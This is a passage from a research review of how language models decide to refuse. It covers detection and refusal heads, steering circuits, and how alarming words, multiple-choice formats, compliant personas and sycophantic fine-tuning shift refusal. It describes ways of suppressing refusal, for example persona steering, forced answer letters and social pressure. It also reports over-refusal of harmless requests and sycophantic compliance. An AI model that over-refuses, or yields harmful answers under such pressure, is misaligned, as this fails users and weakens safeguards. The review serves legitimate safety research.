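In a small experiment with 17 prompts, Frank placed the same keyword in different framings and measured the signal for sensitive content in layer 16 of Qwen, just before the gate. The signal changed with the framing, which suggests that context acts before the later heads add up their contributions. In the hugging request, the benign context "as a greeting" would change how strongly the model represents physical contact before any component that promotes refusal receives that information.

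However, the score is a linear measurement, so words that signal an innocent framing could lower it without changing the keyword's own contribution. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when context acts than of how it acts. In some of the prompts, the score also did not match the model's eventual behaviour.

### Detection heads and refusal heads

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) gives stronger evidence that components depend on each other. The study examined six open models using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to explain how to make a "bomb" or a "model". *Detection heads* attend more to the differing word when it is harmful. *Refusal heads* write along a refusal direction while the model produces its reply. Between these two sets of heads, *safety neurons*, individual units of the MLP blocks, write along the same direction. These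 neurons have no direct access to other positions, so they must work on information that attention has brought to them.

Disabling the detection heads weakened the refusal heads in all six models, and disabling the safety neurons weakened them further. Disabling equal numbers of random components had little effect. These results leave open whether detection heads pass anything on to refusal heads, so Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and neutral runs. The table shows what percentage of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution each swap accounts for. The last column is the first figure minus the second.

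| Model | Neutral output in harmful run | Harmful output in neutral run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7 | 18.2 | −17.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3 | 65.5 | −35.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6 | 70.6 | −36.0 |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1 | 39.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3 | 51.5 | −20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 59.8 | −40.3 |

In five models, the refusal heads followed the detection heads in both directions. Llama 3 was the exception. Chu and colleagues suggest that its route from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads.

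The last column is a double difference, like $N - S$, here expressed as a share of the gap. It is negative in every model, which means that the output of the detection heads matters less when the rest of the model is also processing a harmful prompt. An OR gate would produce this pattern, and so would a signal that levels off once there is enough evidence of harm. The measurement is a projection onto a direction, so it also avoids the scale problem of refusal rates.

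The interaction has another possible explanation. The refusal heads' contribution is an average over the tokens of the reply, so if inserting the harmful output turns a helpful reply into a refusal, the refusal's own words could raise the contribution of heads that respond to refusal text. Measuring only the first token would remove this effect. The test also covers only several signs of the same harm, so it does not show how a benign cue would interact with a harmful one.

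To test how strengthening this pathway affects harmless requests, Chu and colleagues multiplied the output weights of the identified components and gave the models 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal rose in five of the six models, most of all in Mistral, from 31.6 to 48.3 percent, and fell in Llama 2 from 69.4 to 64.2 percent. The researchers describe the changes as marginal, but Mistral's increase of about 17 percentage points is substantial. A detector that responds to alarming words will also respond to them in innocent requests, and strengthening its output gives those words more influence on refusal.

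### How late the refusal forms

MLP blocks also matter in Frank's results. In Qwen, swapping the most influential ones had an effect of 5.2 to 8.7 on the direction that marks sensitive content, compared with about 2 for the gate. He did not break these blocks down into features, which leaves much of the computation in the gate-amplifier account unexamined.

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) attribute harmful output mainly to MLP blocks in late layers. In six Qwen and Llama models, they replaced activations from a harmful prompt with those from a matched harmless one and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the harmless run. Late MLP blocks had the largest positive effects, and most attention blocks had effects near zero.

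This is weak evidence against a role for attention. Ganguli and Moraffah changed one block at a time, so they would miss heads in different layers that compensate for each other. Their measure also responds to any difference between the prompts, including the topic. In a worked example, the most likely next token changed from "calor" to "shelter", neither of which opens a refusal or a helpful answer. Replacing every activation in the last layer should reproduce the harmless run's output exactly, which would be the largest possible positive effect. But they report a negative effect there, perhaps because some paired prompts differ in length and their tokens do not line up.

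*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of the late layers by studying refusal across languages in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model is a *mixture of experts*. Nearly every layer has 128 small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router selects six of them for each token. The model tends to answer harmful requests in lower-resource languages when it would refuse the same requests in English.

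Failure to detect harm does not explain this gap, because the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90 in layer 11. The difference between refused and answered requests was almost perpendicular to these directions, which fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal. The harm signal still influences refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had answered before, and only 4 percent of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13 percent of the harmful requests.

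Kompella and Mahajan then estimated each block's effect on the refusal words. Two effects stood out, both in the last layer, where the experts raised the refusal score by 9.5 and the attention heads lowered it by 8.9. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had effects of +10.2 and −10.2 in two late layers. This looks like simple additive competition, but the estimates rely on gradients, which can hide interactions.

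Weakening the opposing attention block gave mixed results. Halving its output made Sarvam refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had answered before. If the block subtracted in proportion to its strength, reducing its output to a quarter should have produced more refusals, but the figure fell to 37 percent. The stronger intervention also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so general damage could explain the drop.

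The router may be a more literal gate. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely associated with harmful prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the English list and those for the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in the last layer, about the level expected by chance. A harm signal that the languages share thus reaches different experts depending on the language. If some of those experts are worse at turning it into a refusal, the same signal would affect refusal differently across languages. The researchers call this a candidate mechanism because they did not reroute tokens to test it.

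A model's ability to recognise harm also appears to be separate in its weights from its ability to produce it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that models could still identify and explain harmful requests after losing a small set of weights that supports writing harmful answers.

### The circuits that steering uses

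Steering changes the refusal signal from outside, and later components turn that change into words. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced which components do this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs over whole replies and estimated the importance of every connection from the steering layer onwards. About a tenth of these connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect, measured on the logits.

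For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also compared the difference-in-means vector with two steering vectors trained in other ways. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet for any two of their circuits, the larger contained about 90 percent or more of the smaller one's connections. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 percent of the effect. This gives a mechanical explanation for Joad and colleagues' finding that many directions act like a single control, because different vectors can act through the same later parts of the model.

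A head's queries and keys determine its *attention pattern*, the weight given to each position, while its *values* determine what it moves from those positions. Cheng and colleagues fixed either the patterns or the values as they were without steering, while steering the rest of the model. They also removed the steering vector's direct effect on the values and on the MLP blocks, leaving its indirect effects in place. The table gives the average loss of steering performance across the three models, in percent.

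| What the researchers blocked | Causing refusals of harmless requests | Stopping refusals of harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| All changes to attention values | 67 | 61 | 64 |
| Direct effect on attention values | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Direct effect on MLP blocks | 46 | 44 | 45 |

Steering therefore works mostly through the MLP blocks and the information that attention heads move, and hardly at all through which tokens the heads attend to. Some heads turned the steering vector into recognisable content. For example, one head in Gemma promoted words similar to "forbidden" with all three vectors. Another counteracted the intervention by writing the opposite of harm-related words.

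The small role of attention patterns follows partly from the way researchers steer. They add the same vector $r$ at every position. Leaving out normalisation, a head's attention score then becomes

$$(x_q + r)^{\top} W (x_k + r) = x_q^{\top} W x_k + r^{\top} W x_k + (x_q + r)^{\top} W r$$

As in the earlier expansion of the score, the last term cancels because it is the same for every key position $k$. The steering vector can still redirect attention through the query, in the middle term, but not through the keys. It also adds the same content to the value at every position. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the head passes this content on wherever it attends.

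In an actual request, signs of harm vary from word to word. They may be strong at "hugging" and absent at "Develop", and an attention head can respond to that difference. In Haiku, "refuse and redirect" lowered attention to an option because harm-detection features were active there. In Qwen 1.8B, the string that suppressed refusals drew attention away from the harmful instruction. Both effects depend on differences between positions, which uniform steering does not create. Cheng and colleagues also began their circuits at layers 12 to 20, where the steering vector enters, so the circuits exclude anything that earlier heads had already selected.

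The finding that steering bypasses attention patterns is therefore weak evidence about whether models use those patterns to settle conflicts. A smooth response to steering also isn't evidence for additive competition, because steering largely leaves out attention patterns, one of the places where features are known to multiply each other. Testing the role of attention patterns requires changes at particular positions, such as strengthening a harm feature on only one word of a request.

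## Conflict experiments: refusal against wording, answer format, persona and sycophancy

Changing one word of a request is much easier than changing one feature inside a model. Researchers have set refusal against something else the model has learned by changing the request's wording, the answer format, the model's persona or its training. Few of these experiments include all four measurements needed to calculate a double difference on a scale where effects can add.

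### Alarming words in harmless requests

Over-refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest contains handwritten harmless prompts, such as the earlier question about killing a Python process, and unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts. Comparing a model's responses to XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts shows whether it can tell harm from alarming wording. To measure the effect of the wording itself, researchers also need harmful and harmless prompts that don't sound alarming.

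In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) assembled all four groups from existing datasets and sorted the harmful prompts using a fixed list of alarming words. The table gives the percentage of the 120 prompts in each group that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused.

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless | 59 | 8 |

Alarming words raised the refusal rate by 51 percentage points on harmless prompts but did not change it on harmful ones. A ceiling effect could produce all of this apparently strong interaction. The words add 2.8 to the log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts. If they add the same amount on harmful prompts, and the true refusal rate for harmful prompts without them is 99.5 percent, they would raise that rate to 99.97 percent. Samples of 120 harmful prompts would then more likely than not show 100 percent refusal both with and without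 the words.

Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which gave coefficients of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words, and concluded that refusal depends mainly on harm. The regression has one fixed coefficient for each influence, so it treats their effects as additive and can't test whether they are. Qwen also refused every harmful prompt, so the data put no upper limit on the coefficient for harm, and its value must depend partly on how the fitting method restricts large coefficients.

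To avoid a ceiling effect, Kwon repeated the comparison in SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66 percent of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59 percent of those without. If each group again had 120 prompts, this gap is only slightly larger than one standard error. SmolLM2 refused 12 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words, so additive competition predicts about 9 percent for those without. The regression coefficient for alarming words was 0.55, compared with an effect of 0.30 among harmful prompts alone. This suggests a larger effect among harmless prompts, but the difference could easily be chance.

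The groups also differ in source as well as wording. The harmful prompts come from one dataset, but the alarming harmless ones come from XSTest and the plain harmless ones from Alpaca. Kwon therefore treats the 51-point gap as an upper limit on the effect of the words. Any double difference calculated from these groups would compare a difference within one dataset with a difference between two others.

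*Mood Matters* (2026) tests how sentence form affects refusal. Models refused harmful requests most often when the requests were phrased as imperatives (100 percent) or declaratives (98 percent). These forms also had the highest rates of over-refusal of harmless requests, at 25 and 30 percent. The paper suggests that sentence form contributes to refusal independently of content. That would fit additive competition, but the refusal rates for harmful requests are so close to 100 percent that the results cannot show whether sentence form contributes equally for harmful and harmless requests.

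The researchers found a single internal feature using only conditional sentences, and strengthening it caused refusals in every sentence form. Control steering caused refusals about 18 percent of the time. The different forms therefore seem to influence refusal through something they share. Weakening the influence of sentence form led to harmful compliance in only 8 percent of cases, so evidence of harm can apparently sustain a refusal without that influence.

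### The same word in different prompts

Single words can have large effects on over-refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym. This lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing a non-influential word changed them by at most 2 points.

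Their main experiment comes closer to a test of additivity than any comparison of refusal rates. They appended 24 harm words, each paired with a neutral word of similar length, to each of 96 prompts, and recorded Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before its reply. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, let $D_{pw}$ be the activation with the harm word minus the activation with the neutral word. They split this shift into four parts:

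$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average shift, $A_p$ is what prompt $p$ adds to it for every word pair, and $B_w$ is what word pair $w$ adds for every prompt. The remainder, $I_{pw}$, is specific to the combination of prompt $p$ and word pair $w$.

If every harm word pushed the activation by a fixed amount, the shift would not depend on the prompt, and both $A_p$ and $I_{pw}$ would be zero. Instead, $\mu$ accounted for 30 percent of the shift's squared length, $A_p$ for 32 percent, $B_w$ for 15 percent and $I_{pw}$ for 23 percent, so the two prompt-dependent terms made up 55 percent. Only $I_{pw}$ is an interaction between prompts and words in the usual statistical sense, but $A_p$ is also evidence against fixed weights, because it means that adding a harm word has a larger effect in some prompts than in others.

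These shares cover changes in every direction, many of which may be unrelated to refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the shift along the shared direction $\mu$, using prompts and words they had left out when computing $\mu$. They subtracted fixed effects for each prompt and each word from both this shift and the change in refusal rate. The remainders had a correlation of 0.65. If each word shifted the internal signal by the same amount on every prompt, there would have been nothing left to correlate.

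The direction also had a causal effect on refusal. Adding half of the shared shift to prompts with neutral words raised the refusal rate by about 9 percentage points, while adding random directions of the same size changed it by at most 2 points.

The researchers appended each of 71,583 words to two sets of harmless prompts, 48 that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse and 40 that it almost never refuses, and ranked the words by how far they moved the activation along the shared direction. Rankings from two halves of the first set correlated at 0.95, but rankings from the two sets correlated at only 0.32. "Bomb" ranked higher than 97 percent of words in the first set and 70 percent in the second. If each word had a fixed weight, the order would be the same in both sets, and no rescaling that preserves order can reconcile the two rankings. Unless the second ranking was far noisier than the first, this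 is strong evidence that a word's effect on the signal depends on the request around it.

The reason the effect varies is less clear. When the researchers appended the ten highest-ranked words to 20 harmless prompts, refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words, and in nearly all of these refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. The harm word may therefore have changed how the model interpreted the request, just as adding "as a greeting" might change how it interprets the hugging request.

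The researchers also tried six groups of words, 24 in total, that they expected to make requests seem more acceptable, including words about education, defence and professional work. None of the groups reliably lowered refusal, and words suggesting containment raised it by 7.5 percentage points. By contrast, words naming a tone or style lowered refusals of harmless prompts by 30 points. A word that sounds innocent to a person is evidently not always a benign cue for the model, although a single appended word is a much weaker cue than a context that makes an innocent purpose clear.

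Attention seems to play a smaller role here than in the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tokens just before Qwen's reply attended no more to a harm word than to its neutral counterpart. Direct attention to the word contributed 1 percent of the shift at those tokens, while late MLP blocks contributed 73 percent. Earlier attention heads could still have moved information about the word to these blocks indirectly, through other positions.

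### Answer format

The required answer format can also compete with refusal, which matters for evaluation because many safety tests use multiple-choice questions. WMDP, for example, has 3,668 such questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which evaluators use to estimate a model's hazardous knowledge. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave these questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with and without the answer options.

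Over repeated runs, Llama refused the open-ended questions about 10 percent of the time and Qwen about 1 percent. Both models refused almost none of the multiple-choice versions, and their accuracy on these was about the same whether or not they tended to refuse the open-ended version. A high WMDP score is therefore evidence that a model has the knowledge, but only weak evidence about whether it would refuse to share it in ordinary use.

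The researchers then compared activations with a refusal direction computed from a separate dataset. In layer 11 of Llama, activations for the open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Questions that the model refused more often had higher similarities in the open-ended format, but not in the multiple-choice format.

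Taken at face value, this is an interaction, because the difference between often-refused and never-refused questions depends on the format. It resembles a gate that the multiple-choice format closes. But the researchers sorted the questions by how often the model refused them in open-ended form, which tends to exaggerate the difference in that format relative to others. A cosine also depends on the activation's total length, so it can fall even if the refusal signal does not. The researchers also did not track harmfulness separately, so a closed gate would look the same as a harm feature that never formed.

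To test how the answer letter competes with a refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that most directly promoted the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. The probability of "I", which opened 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals, rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. If the probability lost by the correct letter had been spread across all other words in proportion to their original probabilities, "I" would have reached only about 0.012, so disabling the heads specifically favoured refusal. Refusal still remained unlikely in Llama, and it did not return in Qwen.

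The researchers conclude that selecting an answer suppresses the formation of a refusal. This is doubtful for the heads they disabled, which are in layers 24 to 31. The refusal signal was already low in layer 11, and later layers cannot affect earlier ones at the same position. The heads probably compete with refusal words near the output, while something earlier keeps the refusal signal low.

That earlier influence may come from the instruction about how to answer. Refusal remained substantial when the prompt only supplied options, but requiring a one-letter reply lowered the probability that Llama would begin with "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. Part of this drop reflects the restricted reply, since the same requirement would make "I" an unlikely first word even for a question about geography. Separating this effect from a change in refusal would require testing harmless questions in both formats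 and measuring the refusal signal in each. In Haiku, which also had to reply with a letter, a stated harmful purpose still activated refusal features, which disrupted the choice of answer.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with access to tools still represented much of a request's harmfulness, but used a different decision threshold for refusing. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before any instruction to use it. A change in threshold alone would be a change in the bias $b$, which is compatible with additive competition.

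*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that, in models that accept images, a cue that an image was attached changed refusals of harmful requests in no fixed direction, and that the effect varied with the surface form of the request. This suggests an interaction between the cue and the surface form. If the effect really reverses direction, rescaling cannot remove the interaction. The researchers could see this only with requests that left room for change, because on OR-Bench's harmful prompts the outcome was already at its limit.

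### Persona

A model's persona is the character it adopts in conversation, such as a patient or hostile one. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) investigated whether a compliant persona affects refusal, and at what stage. They computed a persona direction by subtracting average activations under instructions to be evasive from those under instructions to be direct and informative. They added this direction in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tried to restore refusal on 313 harmful prompts. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

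| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added in layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona, and refusal direction added in layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Persona, and refusal direction added in layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Persona, then removed in layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona, then removed in layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona, then removed in layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |

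Adding the refusal direction before the persona did not restore refusals, but adding it afterwards restored some of them in Llama and all of them in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the model first computes a refusal signal, and the persona then determines whether it leads to a refusal.

The fifth row, which they regard as their strongest evidence, doesn't support this order. Removing the persona direction in layer 20 right after adding it there mostly undoes the intervention, so refusal would return regardless of the persona's normal role. The rows for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removal still worked well at layer 22 but much less well at layer 24, which suggests that the intervening layers had begun to turn the persona signal into something else.

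The stage at which the persona acts also depends on where the researchers added it. A change in layer 20 can only affect processing from that layer onwards. A persona given in a real prompt is present from the start, so it could influence refusal much earlier.

The experiment also does not show whether the persona gates refusal or subtracts from it. The researchers measured refusal with no intervention, with the persona alone and with the persona plus the refusal direction, but not with the refusal direction alone on the same harmful prompts, so they cannot compare the joint effect with the separate ones. Even if they had tested the refusal direction alone, the refusal rate could hardly have shown an increase, because Llama already refused 97.4 percent of these prompts. Refusal partly recovered when they added the refusal direction in layer 22, as one would expect if the persona lowered the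 refusal score by a fixed amount and the refusal direction raised it again.

The two influences overlapped because several of the instructions for the evasive persona were to refuse or withhold information. The persona direction is therefore partly a contrast between complying and refusing. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two directions were partly opposed, but one was not simply the reverse of the other. The persona also did not always replace a refusal with a harmful answer. In Llama, 56 percent of replies under the persona were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off topic.

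### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. If it makes models more willing to grant harmful requests, reducing it should strengthen refusal. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they compared sycophantic and independent answers to the same 1,400 prompts and selected the SAE feature that differed most between them. Suppressing this feature in the smallest model turned 57 percent of initially sycophantic answers into objective ones.

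For a lasting change, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of sycophantic and ordinary answers while adding the sycophancy feature to the activations. The added feature pushed the models towards the sycophantic answers, so the weights needed to change less to fit them. Once the researchers stopped adding the feature, the models were less sycophantic than models fine-tuned on the same answers without it.

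Refusal did not reliably improve. In the largest model, the number of sycophantic answers to 400 test prompts fell from 345 to 131, but refusals of 296 harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points and refusal fell by 7. Subtracting the feature during fine-tuning raised sycophancy in all three models and changed refusal little.

As a control, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three randomly chosen SAE features per model. At small doses, the selected feature controlled sycophancy better than any random one. But random features could increase refusal as much as the selected feature did, or more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reduced sycophancy caused the gains in refusal, since adding almost any feature during fine-tuning might have produced them.

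Wang, Zou and Wu next added two or three sentences of social pressure to the same harmful requests. These sentences urged the model to answer and appealed, for example, to trust or disappointment. Each pair in the table shows the percentage of requests refused without pressure, then with it.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Sycophantic fine-tuning | Same, with feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 41.9 / 65.2 | 41.9 / 57.4 | 75.7 / 75.0 |
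| 9B | 87.2 / 90.9 | 78.4 / 65.5 | 76.7 / 80.1 |
| 35B | 88.9 / 91.9 | 80.4 / 64.2 | 85.8 / 90.5 |

In the two larger models, pressure raised refusal by 3 to 4 percentage points before fine-tuning but lowered it by 13 to 16 points after sycophantic fine-tuning. Because the effect changes direction, a ceiling or a different scale cannot explain the contrast. Adding the feature during training prevented this drop. The smallest model refused more often under pressure even after sycophantic fine-tuning.

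This is an interaction between training and pressure, and it is consistent with additive competition. Fine-tuning can change a feature's weight, so pressure could have little weight in the original model and a negative weight in the sycophantic model, even if both models combine evidence by adding it. To test for an interaction within one model, the researchers would also need borderline or harmless requests with and without pressure.

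They also reported no random-feature control for the requests with pressure, where they used larger doses than in the matched comparison of sycophancy (up to 80 in the 9B model, compared with at most 5). In the 35B model, strong doses of random features could reduce sycophancy as much as the selected feature did. The recovery under pressure may therefore come from disrupting the fine-tuning in general rather than from changing the sycophancy feature specifically.
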